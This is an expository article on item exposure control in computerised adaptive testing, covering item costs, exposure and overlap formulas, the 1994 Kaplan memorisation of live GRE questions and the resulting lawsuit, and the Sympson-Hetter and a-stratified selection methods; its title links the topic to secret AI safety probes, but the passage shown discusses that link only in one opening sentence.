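# Item Exposure Control and Item-Bank Security in High-Stakes Testing, and What They Imply for Secret AI Safety Probes

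## Secret test questions: how they are reused and how reuse weakens them

Item exposure control is the part of educational testing that deals with how often examinees see each question and how to keep questions useful after people have seen them. It matters most in high-stakes tests, which decide who enters a university or who may practise as a nurse or doctor. The agencies that run these tests keep most of their questions secret and reuse them many times. Each use shows a question to people who may remember it, write it down or sell it. People who test AI models face a similar problem when they have a limited stock of secret prompts for checking whether a model behaves safely.

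Testing specialists call a question, together with its answer key and statistics, an *item*. An agency's *item bank* is all the items it holds, whether or not they are in use, and its *item pool* is the part of the bank it draws tests from at a given time. The person taking the test is the *examinee*.

### Why agencies reuse items

Good test items are expensive. Gierl and Lai (2013), in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, cite an estimate of $1,500 to $2,500 per finished item. They combine this with an estimate that a 40-item computer test given twice a year needs a bank of at least 2,000 items, which puts the cost of the bank alone at $3 million to $5 million. The National Academies' *Item Development* (2022) gives a compatible industry range, from hundreds of dollars to just under $3,000 for writing, reviewing and trying out an item, but notes that published figures are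 scarce. Both works cite the same researcher, Rudner, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. The US government's survey of school achievement, which the Academies were examining, pays far more, about $3,700 to write and review an average item and roughly $36,500 to try it out. About half of its new items then fail the trial, so the programme has to develop two for each one it needs.

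The trial, or pretest, takes time as well as money. NBME (2026) describes the process at the National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States, where committees drawn from more than 400 experts write and review the questions, sometimes over several rounds. Approved questions then go into real exams unscored, so that statisticians can see whether they are unexpectedly hard or easy and whether they separate stronger examinees from weaker ones. The answers have to come from a large sample that resembles the people who will take the test, which *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) calls a real burden for any programme that keeps refreshing its pool of questions. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) points out that pretesting also creates a security risk because it shows people questions the agency has not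 yet released, and hundreds of people may have read a question before it first counts towards a score.

Old items also keep the score scale steady. Colleges use scores to admit students, and agencies set pass marks for professions. A score therefore has to mean the same thing from one year to the next, as Haertel (2004) stresses in *The Behavior of Linking Items in Test Equating*. Two versions of a test (*forms*) are rarely equally hard, so agencies adjust the scores for the difference, which they call *equating*. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, traces alternate forms to the US Army's intelligence test of the First World War, whose makers assigned items to forms at random, partly to prevent cheating. He traces equating through shared items to the SAT, the American college admission test, in 1941.

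In the shared-item method, last year's group took form Y, this year's group takes form X, and both answer a common block of items, the *anchor*. If this year's group does better on the anchor, the agency concludes that the group is more able and adjusts for that. It attributes any remaining difference between scores on X and Y to the forms. The anchor therefore has to contain old items, which must be kept secret. If many of this year's examinees have *preknowledge* of the anchor, meaning that they know its items in advance, they look more able than they are and form X looks harder than it is. The agency then compensates by raising scores on form X, including those of examinees who never cheated. *The Impact of Item Preknowledge on Scaling and Equating* (Akın Arıkan and Cohen, 2023) simulated preknowledge and found a large effect on equated scores.

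Stocking, Ward and Potenza (1997), in *Simulating the Use of Disclosed Items in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe a continuous testing environment as one that offers the test throughout the year, at the test taker's convenience, and not just on a few set dates. Computers pushed agencies towards this schedule. Wainer (2000), in *CATs*, compares the old gymnasium full of desks, which needed only a couple of proctors and where one more examinee cost almost nothing, with the typical computer test centre of eight to ten cubicles. These centres are too small to test everyone on the same morning and too expensive to leave empty between test dates. By 1999 four large American programmes were giving more than a million computer tests a year.

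When an agency gives a paper test form once and then discards it, every examinee sees every item, so exposure rates are as high as they can be. This does no harm as long as everyone takes the test at the same time, because no one who has finished can help someone who has yet to start. When a pool of items is in continuous use, each examinee sees only a small part of it, but earlier examinees can tell later ones what they saw, and an item is worth stealing for as long as it stays in the pool.

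### How an adaptive test chooses items

Many tests that run all year are *adaptive*, meaning that a computer picks each item based on the examinee's earlier answers, with a harder item after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. Items that are too easy or too hard for an examinee reveal little about their ability, so an adaptive test can reach the same precision with fewer items.

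To do this the program needs a model of how a person's ability and an item's properties together produce an answer. The *three-parameter logistic model*, which Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe as one of the most widely used, is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability of a right answer and θ (theta) is the examinee's ability, usually on a scale where the average is 0 and most people fall between −2 and 2. The other three letters describe the item, and the agency estimates them from pretest answers.

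- **b** is the item's difficulty, a point on the same scale as ability. Zhuang and colleagues gloss it as the ability at which an examinee has a 50% chance of a right answer, which is exact only when c is zero. In general the chance at that point is (1 + c)/2.
- **a** is its discrimination: how steeply the chance of a right answer climbs as ability passes b.
- **c** is the chance that someone of very low ability gets the item right anyway, mostly by guessing.

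On an item with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.2, an examinee at θ = −2 has about a 30% chance of answering correctly, one at θ = 0 has a 60% chance, and one at θ = 2 has a 90% chance. If a is 2 instead, the chances at θ = −2 and θ = 2 become 21% and 99%, so a single answer separates the weak examinee from the strong one much better.

*Item information* measures how much an answer to the item adds to the precision of the estimate of θ, and it varies with the examinee's ability. When c is zero, it equals a² × P × (1 − P), leaving aside a scaling constant that some versions of the model include. This is largest when P is one half, so an item is most informative for people whose ability equals its difficulty. Because a is squared, the peak information of an item with a = 2 is four times that of an item with a = 1 and sixteen times that of an item with a = 0.5.

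The obvious rule is to give the examinee the unused item with the most information at the current estimate of θ. Han and Huh, in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, call this rule greedy and show why with an example of four items. One item has a = 0.5 and b = 0, and at every ability from −3 to 3 at least one of the other three is more informative. The program therefore never chooses it, even though the item may have nothing wrong with it and the agency paid for it like the rest.

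The rule also gives different people the same items. The program has no information about an examinee before the first answer, so it starts everyone at the same estimate, often the average. Unless the selection is partly random, everyone gets the same first item. The second is one of two, depending on whether the first answer was right, and the third is one of four at most. Many examinees have abilities near the middle of the scale, so many of these paths stay close together and lead to the same few items with high a. Wainer reports that in real programmes, 15 to 20 percent of the pool commonly supplies more than half of the items that examinees see.

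### Exposure rate and test overlap

An item's *exposure rate* is the share of examinees who see it. *Test overlap* is the average share of items that two examinees have in common. *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate* (Chen, Ankenmann and Spray, 1999) shows how test overlap follows from exposure rates.

Suppose each examinee gets L items from a pool of N. The exposure rates of all the items must then add up to L, so their average is L/N, whatever the selection rule. Now take two examinees at random. If an item has exposure rate r, the chance that both of them saw it is r × r. Adding up these squares over the whole pool gives the number of items the two can expect to share, and dividing by L turns that into a proportion. A sum of squares can always be split into a part that depends on the average and a part that depends on the variance, and the result,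 for a large number of examinees, is

overlap = N × S² / L + L / N

where S² is the variance of the exposure rates across the pool. The second term is the overlap that would remain if the program used every item equally often. The first is the price of uneven use.

With a pool of 400 items and a test of 40, equal use gives each item an exposure rate of 0.1, so the variance of the rates is zero and the overlap is 10%. If the program instead uses only 100 of the items, and uses them equally, each of those has an exposure rate of 0.4 and the other 300 have a rate of zero. The average is still 0.1, but the variance is 0.03, so the first term is 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 and the overlap is 40%, the same as for an evenly used pool of 100 items.

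Simulated tests come out much like this. Chen and colleagues report 7,000 simulated tests of 20 items each from a pool of 360 mathematics items. With greedy selection and nothing to restrain it, about 61% of the pool never appeared at all, at least one item went to every single examinee, and the overlap was 30%. Random selection from the same pool gave under 6%. (Random selection would throw away the advantage of adapting, so no agency would want to go that far.)

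Buying more items reduces overlap less than one would expect. In another set of simulations that Chen and colleagues describe, with 30-item tests, doubling the pool from 360 items to 720 cut the overlap only from 37% to 34%. In the formula, doubling the pool halved the even-use term, from about 8% to 4%. It also roughly halved the variance of the exposure rates, but the formula multiplies that variance by N/L, which had doubled, so the uneven-use term stayed at about 30%. Wainer (2000), in *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law*, concluded that with the selection methods of the time, a pool's size had to grow exponentially for its security to grow linearly, which no agency could afford. Spreading use more evenly is cheaper, so agencies cap how often the program may show any one item.

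### Exposed items and compromised items

Anthony Zara of the testing company Pearson VUE argues in *Defining Item Compromise* (2006), a conference paper that the American nursing regulators' council hosts, that exposure rates, though easy to count, should not be treated as a measure of damage. An item is exposed as soon as examinees have seen it, but it becomes *compromised* when some future examinees know it before they are tested. Showing an item once to the wrong candidate can compromise it, Zara notes, while an agency might show another item to hundreds of thousands of people without compromising it.

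Under Zara's own definition, an item is compromised when an agency has evidence that its performance has changed over some period, usually by becoming easier, and good reason to believe that the cause is either distribution of its content outside the test or overexposure to test takers. A change in the statistics alone is not enough. Zara gives the example of an item about HIV, which examinees would have found much harder in 1983 than in 2006 because the public had since learned about the disease. He also distinguishes the compromise of an item from the compromise of a test, which happens only when known items inflate scores. One leaked item in a long test may not raise scores enough to matter.

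The definition can miss small leaks. If five people buy an item that five thousand others answer honestly, its statistics will barely change, so the item is not compromised under Zara's definition, even though five scores may be false. Zara concedes that inflation of individual scores is very hard to detect systematically. An exposure rate measures how many people have had the chance to leak an item. How many did so depends on who they were and what they stood to gain, which no selection program records.

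A candidate can gain preknowledge alone, by taking the test more than once. Zara mentions a national high-stakes programme that was gathering evidence that candidates treated their first attempt as study and tried seriously only on the second. An agency can respond by logging which items each person has seen and withholding them from that person's next attempt, provided that it recognises returning candidates, who may use a slightly altered name.

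### How preknowledge raises a score

The three-parameter model estimates an examinee's ability from his or her answers, using P, the probability of a correct answer. An examinee who already knows an item answers it correctly with a probability close to 1, whatever his or her ability. But the program still uses the a, b and c that the agency estimated when the item was secret, so it treats the correct answer as evidence of a high θ. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides, 2007) also describes this effect, explaining that familiarity lowers the real difficulty of the item and makes the ability estimates too high.

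The size of the effect depends on the overlap. Consider again a 40-item test, simplified so that it is non-adaptive and every item has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0. An examinee of exactly average ability has a 50% chance on each item and can expect 20 right answers. Suppose a friend took the test last week, memorised all 40 items and passed them on. At 10% overlap, the examinee will meet about 4 of them and get those right, and can expect 18 right answers on the other 36. The expected total is 22, which corresponds to a θ of 0.2 under the model. At 40% overlap, the examinee meets 16 known items and can expect 28 right answers, for a θ of about 0.85. If abilities follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the first result moves an average examinee from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and the second to the 80th, even though memorising the items would not help with any other question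 on the subject.

The calculation is more complicated in a real adaptive test. Early right answers lead the program to select harder items, and if the examinee does not know those, wrong answers will pull the ability estimate part of the way back. But the items an informant is most likely to have seen are the highly discriminating ones that the program selects most often, and these move the estimate most.

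Few people can memorise 40 items, but several people can divide the work and pool what they remember. With three informants who together recall everything they saw, the next examinee would know about 27% of the test in advance if the program used all 400 items evenly, and about 78% if it used only 100. In 1994 a test-preparation firm showed that this was practical by memorising some 200 live questions from the GRE, the American test for admission to graduate school.

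## The GRE in 1994: a test-preparation firm memorises 200 live questions

The firm was Kaplan Educational Centers, the largest test-preparation company in the world. The questions belonged to the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American nonprofit that makes the GRE. ETS thanked Kaplan for reporting the weakness and sued it a few weeks later. The fullest account of the episode is federal judge J. Frederick Motz's opinion in that lawsuit, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* (1997).

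### One pool at a time

ETS first put the GRE on computers in 1992, with the same fixed set of questions as the paper test. The adaptive version followed in November 1993. It was about half as long as the paper test, and examinees could choose their own day. Motz explains that this flexible scheduling depended on the idea that no two people would get the same exam, which required a large enough pool and a good enough selection program. For the next eleven months ETS drew every adaptive GRE from a single pool. In early October 1994 it switched to a second pool, which it was still using when Kaplan came forward in December.

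Researchers at ETS had foreseen the problem. Stocking (1993) pointed out in *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm CAT* that agencies had protected paper tests by limiting how often they reused a form and how often a candidate could retake it, and that continuous adaptive testing needed other methods. Eignor, Steffen and colleagues (1993) report in *Case Studies in Computer Adaptive Test Design Through Simulation* that the GRE's designers adopted one, an extended form of the Sympson-Hetter method, which caps how often the program may show any one item. But the cap doesn't limit how long an item stays in use, so a list made in November 1993 would still have been useful the following September. In *Three Practical Issues for Modern Adaptive Testing Item Pools*, Stocking (1994) warned that a pool in continuous use might not keep exposure and overlap low enough.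 The remedy from Stocking's simulations was to keep several pools and have the computer pick one at random before each test.

*ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a campaign group and persistent critic of ETS, quotes several blunter internal warnings from the court documents. A year before the launch, two test developers wrote that they feared examinees would remember questions and reveal them to friends or a coaching school, and that a group might memorise different parts of the pool and combine them. Another test designer wrote that no amount of exposure control could rule out an organised group doing this. FairTest chose these quotations to make a case, but Motz also records that some people at ETS were worried about security while the company was bringing the test to market. According to The Dartmouth's *New computerized test may be tougher* (1993), ETS's spokesman said at the launch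 that the company had no long-term strategy for security problems because students could take the computer version only once. Although that rule kept candidates from seeing the same questions again, they could still pass them on to friends.

At a New York State Senate committee hearing on computerised testing in May 1994, Kaplan and others questioned whether a GRE that ran all year could be secure. ETS assured the committee that the programme "has chosen to use many pools of questions simultaneously". Stocking's simulations supported this arrangement, but ETS was using only one pool. Motz calls the assurance "ill-founded", and FairTest accuses ETS of misleading the legislature.

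Money may explain the gap between the research and the practice. Winton Manning, a former ETS senior vice president, wrote in *The Test No One Needs* (1995) that the adaptive GRE cost roughly twice as much to give as the paper version and that ETS had "skimped" on its question pools to keep the cost from rising further. Manning opposed adaptive testing altogether and had retired before the launch, so his account is an informed guess. In *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (Los Angeles Times, 1994), ETS president Nancy Cole said more mildly, "We don't have an infinite supply of questions."

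### How Kaplan compiled the list

Jose Ferreira, who ran Kaplan's GRE courses, had found a flaw in the GRE before. In October 1993 ETS tried out a new type of question, and Ferreira worked out how to answer it without the reasoning it was supposed to test. Kaplan told ETS, which withdrew the questions.

In August 1994 Ferreira and three other Kaplan employees took the adaptive GRE. They testified that they wanted to get a feel for the test, for example to see whether its graphs were simpler than those on paper, and were not investigating its security. Ferreira said their reports still raised doubts about the size of the question pool. ETS then changed pools, which made anything the four had remembered useless. Three more employees took the test between 28 October and 15 November and wrote down the questions they could recall, and Ferreira saw that their tests had overlapped heavily. Jonathan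 Grayer, Kaplan's new president, wanted to know whether the problem was regional or national, so in late November and early December another 15 employees took the test in different parts of the country. Ferreira used their reports to compile a list of about 200 questions then in use.

Kaplan sent 22 people, but the four who went in August saw only the first pool. At most 18 people therefore produced the list, an average of about 11 different questions each. They must have remembered more than that, since many of them had seen the same questions. Ferreira told the Los Angeles Times that their instructions were to remember whatever they could. They could probably have done better if they had agreed beforehand on who would memorise which part of the test.

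Kaplan said that it had 70 to 80 percent of the questions on the test. If it meant the whole pool, the pool held fewer than 300 questions across the verbal, quantitative and analytical sections, which would have been remarkably small. Stocking had found pools adequate when they were as large as six to eight paper tests. That would be about 1,000 to 2,000 questions, judging by Manning's figure of just under 500 for two or three new paper forms. Kaplan may instead have meant the share of questions that the next examinee could expect to recognise. Two hundred questions could make up most of a typical test even if the pool was much larger, because selection programs draw heavily on a small part of it.

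Grayer reached Cole by telephone on 9 December, and the list arrived the next day. Ferreira had formatted it to look as if it came straight from ETS's database. The two companies met on 12 December, when ETS thanked Kaplan and Grayer insisted that ETS immediately stop giving the adaptive GRE. In a later call, Cole allegedly told Grayer that the questions on Kaplan's list were old. Two more Kaplan employees then took the test and found the same questions still in use.

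### What ETS changed

ETS announced on 15 December that it would suspend the adaptive GRE for the last week of the month. About 100,000 of that year's 420,000 GRE candidates were taking the test by computer, according to Deseret News' *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found* (1994), and many who had booked for that week had application deadlines to meet. ETS gave the test in only three weeks of January 1995, and in two or three weeks of each month from February to August, depending on demand. This gave people fewer days to collect questions or use them.

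From January ETS also began to rotate its question pools, so that a stolen list would soon go out of date, and developed new pools faster. Cole promised procedures to reduce the proportion of students who saw any one question. ETS postponed the GRE's move to computer-only testing from 1997 to 1999. Its spokesman told The Daily Pennsylvanian that the delay would give students and administrators more flexibility, while Kaplan's spokeswoman credited Kaplan's research.

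The same ETS spokesman said there had been "no chance" of students cheating by memorising earlier questions, because the pools were too large, though he also promised more pools and hundreds of additional questions. Cole later contradicted him in a deposition that FairTest quotes, accepting that in November 1994 one or two good memorisers could have given a later examinee a substantial advantage. Cole was troubled that so few people had memorised so many questions and that their tests had overlapped so much.

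ETS then began to test its earlier assumptions. Motz lists studies of how much different examinees' tests overlapped, how much foreknowledge of the questions would raise a score, how easily people could memorise the questions, and how to detect suspicious patterns of answers. In Education Week's *Letters* (1995), the GRE's executive director, Charlotte Kuh, and the chair of its board, Debra Stewart, wrote that ETS had found no statistical evidence that some students had gained an unfair advantage. This is weak reassurance, since small leaks barely show in such statistics. ETS kept much of the later analysis internal, including a 1998 report on the GRE's item pools and a 1999 study of overlap and security risks in the live test. The 1998 report covered pools numbered 72 to 75, which suggests that ETS was by then producing pools far faster than in the test's first year, when it used only two.

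ETS met its new target. *Testing ETS* (Hoff, 1999) reports that the GRE was available only on computer by 1999, but that the cost of computerised testing, especially at test centres abroad, had helped push ETS into operating deficits of about $8 million a year. Adding more pools did not stop test-takers from harvesting questions. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) describes students in China, South Korea and Taiwan posting memorised GRE questions online.

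### Public service or sabotage

On 16 December, Kaplan issued a press release about the flaws it had found and wrote to the deans of more than 80 colleges and universities, questioning whether short-term measures could solve a problem it called systemic. It hired a public relations firm and later used the investigation to advertise its research abilities.

ETS saw a commercial motive. Cole told the Los Angeles Times that coaching firms had reason to want computer-based testing to go away, because a paper test on a few fixed dates let them fill large classes, whereas a year-round test would force them to offer more classes and buy computers. Kaplan's spokeswoman replied that cheating was bad for Kaplan's business too.

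ETS also objected that Kaplan had misdescribed the operation, and the record supports ETS. Ferreira told reporters that there had been no organised plan and that Kaplan had done nothing a normal student couldn't do, but Kaplan had sent 15 employees to test centres around the country within a few weeks, which no ordinary student could do. Grayer spoke of hearing the same questions over and over from Kaplan's own students, but Kaplan later acknowledged that it never had evidence of any student cheating. Motz thought that some of the statements by Ferreira and Grayer were apparently untruthful.

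However, the size of the operation supports ETS's case less than it seems to. Three people had been enough to reveal the overlap, and by Cole's own account one or two would have been enough to help a friend. Kaplan needed the other 15 only to prove that the weakness was national, which someone who just wanted a higher score would not have had to do.

### The lawsuit

ETS sued for copyright infringement, breach of contract, fraud and violation of a federal law on stored electronic communications. The GRE's board and Sylvan Learning Systems, which ran the test centres, joined the suit. Both sides asked Motz to decide the case without a trial, and in June 1997 he ruled on each claim.

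Nobody disputed that Kaplan had copied ETS's questions. The copyright claim depended on whether the copying was *fair use*, the American doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission for purposes such as criticism or research. Courts usually weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on its market or value. Motz found that these factors fitted the case badly. ETS had kept the questions confidential, which would normally count against someone who copied them, but Kaplan had shown its copies only to ETS. Kaplan may have shortened the useful life of one question pool, but it may also have made the GRE as a whole more valuable by prompting ETS to secure it.

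Motz therefore asked more broadly whether Kaplan had used the questions fairly, which depended on what it did after compiling the list. If Kaplan had only told ETS about the problem, he wrote, "no reasonable person would conclude that it had acted wrongfully". The publicity campaign was harder to judge. A jury might see it as part of a vigorous public debate, or might conclude that Kaplan was behind in preparing courses for adaptive tests, wanted to discredit the new GRE to gain time, and tried to force ETS to withdraw it by exaggerating how easily anyone could steal the questions. In that case the improvement in security would not excuse the copying, because that would let the ends justify the means. Kaplan objected that it had already turned down a proposal for an adaptive GRE course because the market was too small. Motz replied that ETS could still argue that Kaplan had a longer-term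 interest in delay, and he left the question for a trial.

Motz dismissed the other claims. Everyone who took the adaptive GRE signed a confidentiality statement, but candidates could register by telephone and did not see the statement until the day of the test, when they could no longer get their money back. Motz doubted that the promise was binding, since ETS gave nothing new in exchange for it, and he suggested that ETS tell candidates all its conditions when they registered. He did not have to settle the point, because ETS had not asked for damages on the contract and fraud claims. He thought this might be deliberate, since Kaplan's help with security arguably made up for any harm. He read the law on electronic communications as aimed at people who get into information they have no right to see, whereas ETS itself had shown Kaplan's employees these questions.

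The copyright claim never reached trial. Viadero's *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (1998) reports that under a settlement Motz approved on 21 January 1998, Kaplan paid ETS $150,000 and promised not to memorise and reproduce its questions again. Kaplan did not admit to breaking the law, but it said that some of its actions had been inappropriate and that ETS had suffered harm. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams* (1998), an ETS executive said that Kaplan had created the impression that people could cheat on the computerised GRE, and that ETS had sued to fight that impression. Kaplan's lawyer said that ETS's internal documents proved it had known of the flaw before the launch. The settlement left open whether a company that copies secret test questions to expose a weakness, and then advertises what it found,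 can rely on fair use.

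## Capping how often a question is shown: the Sympson-Hetter method and its successors

The GRE's selection program was already capping how often it showed each question when Kaplan's employees memorised their 200. Two researchers, Sympson and Hetter, had devised the capping method in 1985 for the US armed forces, which were developing an adaptive version of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB). The armed forces use this set of tests to decide who may enlist.

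The developers based the caps on how often questions were seen in the paper test. According to the Defense Manpower Data Center's *CAT-ASVAB Technical Bulletin #1* (2006), the paper ASVAB had six forms. The four tests that decide eligibility to enlist had different questions in every form, so about one applicant in six saw any given question. Each of the other tests appeared in two forms, so about one applicant in three saw its questions. The adaptive ASVAB had only two item pools for each test, which let people who retook it get new questions. To match the paper rates, the developers capped exposure within each pool at 1/3 for the enlistment tests and 2/3 for the rest. The caps therefore reflect the exposure the armed forces had accepted in the paper test, rather than an estimate of how many people can see a question before it leaks.

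### Choosing at random among the best few

The ASVAB researchers had first tried a simpler method in early trials on Apple III microcomputers. The program picked the first item at random from the five most informative in the pool, the second from the top four, the third from the top three and the fourth from the top two. From the fifth item on, it picked the most informative item available. This *5-4-3-2-1* method made the order of the items harder to predict, but the Defense Manpower Data Center reports that examinees still saw the most informative items far too often.

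If the ranking of the items stayed the same from one answer to the next, the program would pick one of the top five, then one of the remaining four, and so on until it had used all five. Every examinee would see the same five items in a different order. In a real test the ranking shifts as the ability estimate changes, so examinees' items overlap somewhat less, but people with similar answers still get many of the same items.

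Kingsbury and Zara proposed in 1989 that the program should keep randomising to the end of the test, always choosing from a group of the same size. Georgiadou and colleagues call this the *randomesque* method. It spreads use across more items, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum exposure rate either, because an item passed over in one draw can be chosen in the next. If an item stays among the best ten for ten draws in a row, its chance of being shown is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

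An agency that randomises in this way controls exposure rates only indirectly, through the size of the group. Stocking and Lewis (1995), in *A New Method of Controlling Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, objected that the best group size can only be found by tedious trial and error and that the answer does not carry over to another pool. But randomisation is easy to set up and understand, and it sometimes does well. Georgiadou and colleagues describe simulations by Davis, using questions that allow partial credit, in which choosing among three items was not enough and choosing among six gave the best balance of exposure, precision and convenience.

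### The Sympson-Hetter method step by step

Sympson and Hetter separated two events that a greedy program treats as one. The program *selects* an item (S) when it finds that the item is the most informative one available for an examinee. It *administers* the item (A) when it actually puts it on the screen. The exposure rate is then

P(A) = P(A|S) × P(S)

where P(S) is the share of examinees for whom the program selects the item and P(A|S) is the chance that it goes on to administer an item it has selected. P(S) depends on the pool and on who takes the test, so the agency has little direct control over it. But it can set P(A|S) to any value it likes. This value is the item's *control parameter*, K, and the agency finds it by simulation before the pool goes into use:

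1. Choose the cap, r, and give every item a K of 1.
2. Create a large group of simulated examinees whose abilities are distributed like those of the real ones. The ASVAB researchers used 1,900, drawn from a normal curve.
3. Give each of them an adaptive test. To simulate an answer, calculate the probability of a right answer from the three-parameter model, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and count the answer as right if the number is below that probability.
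4. Each time the program selects an item, draw another random number. If it is no greater than the item's K, administer the item. If it is greater, go to the next most informative item and draw again. In either case, set the selected item aside for the rest of that examinee's test.
5. When everyone has finished, work out P(S) for each item. If it is above r, set the item's new K to r / P(S). Otherwise set it to 1.
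6. Check that at least as many items have a K of 1 as there are questions in the test. If not, raise the largest values to 1 until there are enough, so that no examinee runs out of items.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with the new values until the highest exposure rate in the pool stops falling.

The real test then uses the final values in the same way, with a random draw each time the program selects an item.

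If the program selects an item for 50% of examinees and the cap is 20%, the item's K is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The program then shows the item to 40% of the examinees it was selected for, which is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of all examinees. This works only because the program sets a rejected item aside. If the item stayed available and the program selected it a second time for the same person, that person's chance of seeing it would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64% instead of 40%.

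One round of simulation is not enough, because rejecting popular items more often makes the program move on to other items, which raises their P(S). The item in the example might now be selected for 60% of examinees. With a K of 0.4, its exposure rate would be 24%, so the next round lowers K to 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33.

The Defense Manpower Data Center gives the highest exposure rate after each round for two ASVAB tests with a cap of 1/3, Arithmetic Reasoning and Paragraph Comprehension. Both began at 100%, because everyone got the same first item. The rates fell to 56% and 54% in the second round and to about 40% in the third. After five or six rounds, they fluctuated slightly around 35% or 36%. Some of the remaining excess over 33.3% may be chance. With 1,900 simulated examinees, the estimate of a true rate of 1/3 has a standard error of about one percentage point, and these figures are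 the highest of many such estimates.

### How low the cap can go

An agency cannot set the cap r below L/N, the length of the test divided by the size of the pool, because the average exposure rate is always L/N and the highest rate cannot be below the average. Van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002), in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, point out that lowering the exposure of popular items therefore has to raise the exposure of others.

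With a 40-item test and a pool of 400, the lowest possible cap is 10%. At that cap the program would have to use every item equally often, including items that measure poorly. A cap of 20% lets the program use better items more often, but it still requires at least 200 different items. If the pool has only 100 items, the lowest possible cap for the same test is 40%, whatever the selection method.

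A cap on exposure also limits test overlap. The expected overlap between two random examinees is the sum of the squared exposure rates divided by the test length, L. The rates themselves sum to L, so if none is above r, the sum of their squares is at most r × L, and the expected overlap is at most r. A 20% cap therefore keeps average overlap at or below 20%, compared with 40% when a program uses only 100 of the 400 items. This limit applies to the average across all examinees, and two people of similar ability may share far more.

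### Caps at each level of ability

A very hard item may be the best choice for every examinee whose ability is above 2 and never be selected for anyone else. If ability follows a standard normal distribution, about 2.3% of examinees are above 2, so the item's exposure rate is 2.3%. That is far below a 20% cap, so its K stays at 1, even though every examinee above 2 sees the item. If the pool has only a few dozen items that hard, those examinees all take nearly the same test.

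A cheat who already knows the early items can exploit this by answering them correctly. That raises the ability estimate, and the program then selects the same hard items it gave to earlier high scorers. A list of items from a few of those high scorers would therefore be much more useful than you would expect from the overall exposure rates.

In further work in 1995, Stocking and Lewis gave each item a separate control parameter for each level of ability, so that the cap applies within each level. Georgiadou and colleagues explain that the parameters then no longer depend on a guess about how many strong and weak people will take the test, and that an agency can set different caps for different levels. The method requires more simulation, because the program needs enough simulated examinees at every level to settle each item's K there.

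Early in a test, the program's estimate of an examinee's ability level is also poor. In the simulations, researchers set the parameters using each examinee's true ability, but in a live test the program has to look them up using its current estimate. Stocking and Lewis found in 2000 that this mismatch made it impossible to hit different targets at different ability levels. Using estimated ability to set the parameters in the simulations too solved part of the problem.

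Capping exposure at each ability level also requires many items. The limit of L/N applies within each level, so a 40-item test with a 20% cap needs at least 200 items in use for people at an ability of 2, just as it does for people of average ability. Few pools have that many good items for the extremes. Georgiadou and colleagues report that when Chang and Twu compared five methods in 1998, Stocking and Lewis's ability-level caps came closest to the desired exposure rates and gave the lowest overlap, but lost some precision, mostly among the strongest and weakest examinees.

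Davey and Parshall tried to reduce overlap more directly by making an item's control parameter depend on which items the examinee has already seen. This stops the same items from repeatedly appearing together. In simulations they ran with Nering, both their method and the caps by ability level generally did better than the original Sympson-Hetter method.

### Making use of neglected items

A cap stops the program from showing an item too often, but doesn't make it use items it never selects. When the program rejects the best item, it moves to the second or third best, so an item that ranks two-hundredth for everyone may still never appear. In *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, Barrada, Mazuela and Olea treat the waste of unused items as an economic problem and overused items as a security problem. The two problems are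 connected because each use of a neglected item replaces a use of another item.

Chang and Ying (1999) argued that greedy selection uses items with high discrimination, a, too early. The ability estimate is least accurate at the start of the test, and the advantage of these items depends on a good estimate. With c at zero, an item with a = 2 is four times as informative as one with a = 1 if the estimate is exact, but about a third less informative if the estimate is off by two points.

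Their method, *a-stratified selection*, divides the pool into strata by discrimination (*a*) and the test into the same number of stages. In the first stage the program uses only the items with the lowest *a*, and it moves up one stratum at each stage. This saves the most discriminating items for the end, when the estimate is close to the examinee's real ability. Within a stratum, the program chooses the item whose difficulty is nearest to the current estimate and ignores how informative the item is. Items with a low *a* therefore get used, because the program doesn't compare them with more discriminating ones.

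In Chang and Ying's simulations, exposure was more even and overlap lower than with greedy selection, though measurement was somewhat less efficient. But the method doesn't cap exposure, so if a stratum contains only a few items of a certain difficulty, everyone who reaches that point gets them. Parshall, Kromrey and Hogarty found that some items were extremely overused. Overuse is more likely when discrimination and difficulty are related. For example, if the hard items are also the most discriminating, the low strata have few hard items for strong examinees.

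Georgiadou and colleagues describe several modifications of the method. Chang, Qian and Ying sorted items into blocks by difficulty and then divided each block by discrimination, so that every stratum contained a full range of difficulties. Parshall, Harmes and Kromrey stopped showing any item that exceeded its target rate until the rate fell again. Leung, Chang and Hau added Sympson-Hetter caps within the strata. Results for the basic method are mixed. Pastor, Dodd and Chang found that it reduced overlap and used more of the pool with only a small loss of precision, while Davis found that it did poorly on every measure, although both studies used partial-credit items.

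Another way to bring neglected items into use is to select items almost at random at first, then give more weight to how informative they are as the test goes on. Revuelta and Ponsoda proposed this *progressive* method in 1998 and combined it with a rule that makes an item unavailable once its exposure rate reaches the cap. Boyd tried the combination on reading passages with six to ten questions each. It kept exposure within the cap and used every passage, whereas simple randomisation used about 70% of them. The Sympson-Hetter method also kept exposure within the cap, but it left much of the pool unused.

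### Updating the limits while the test is running

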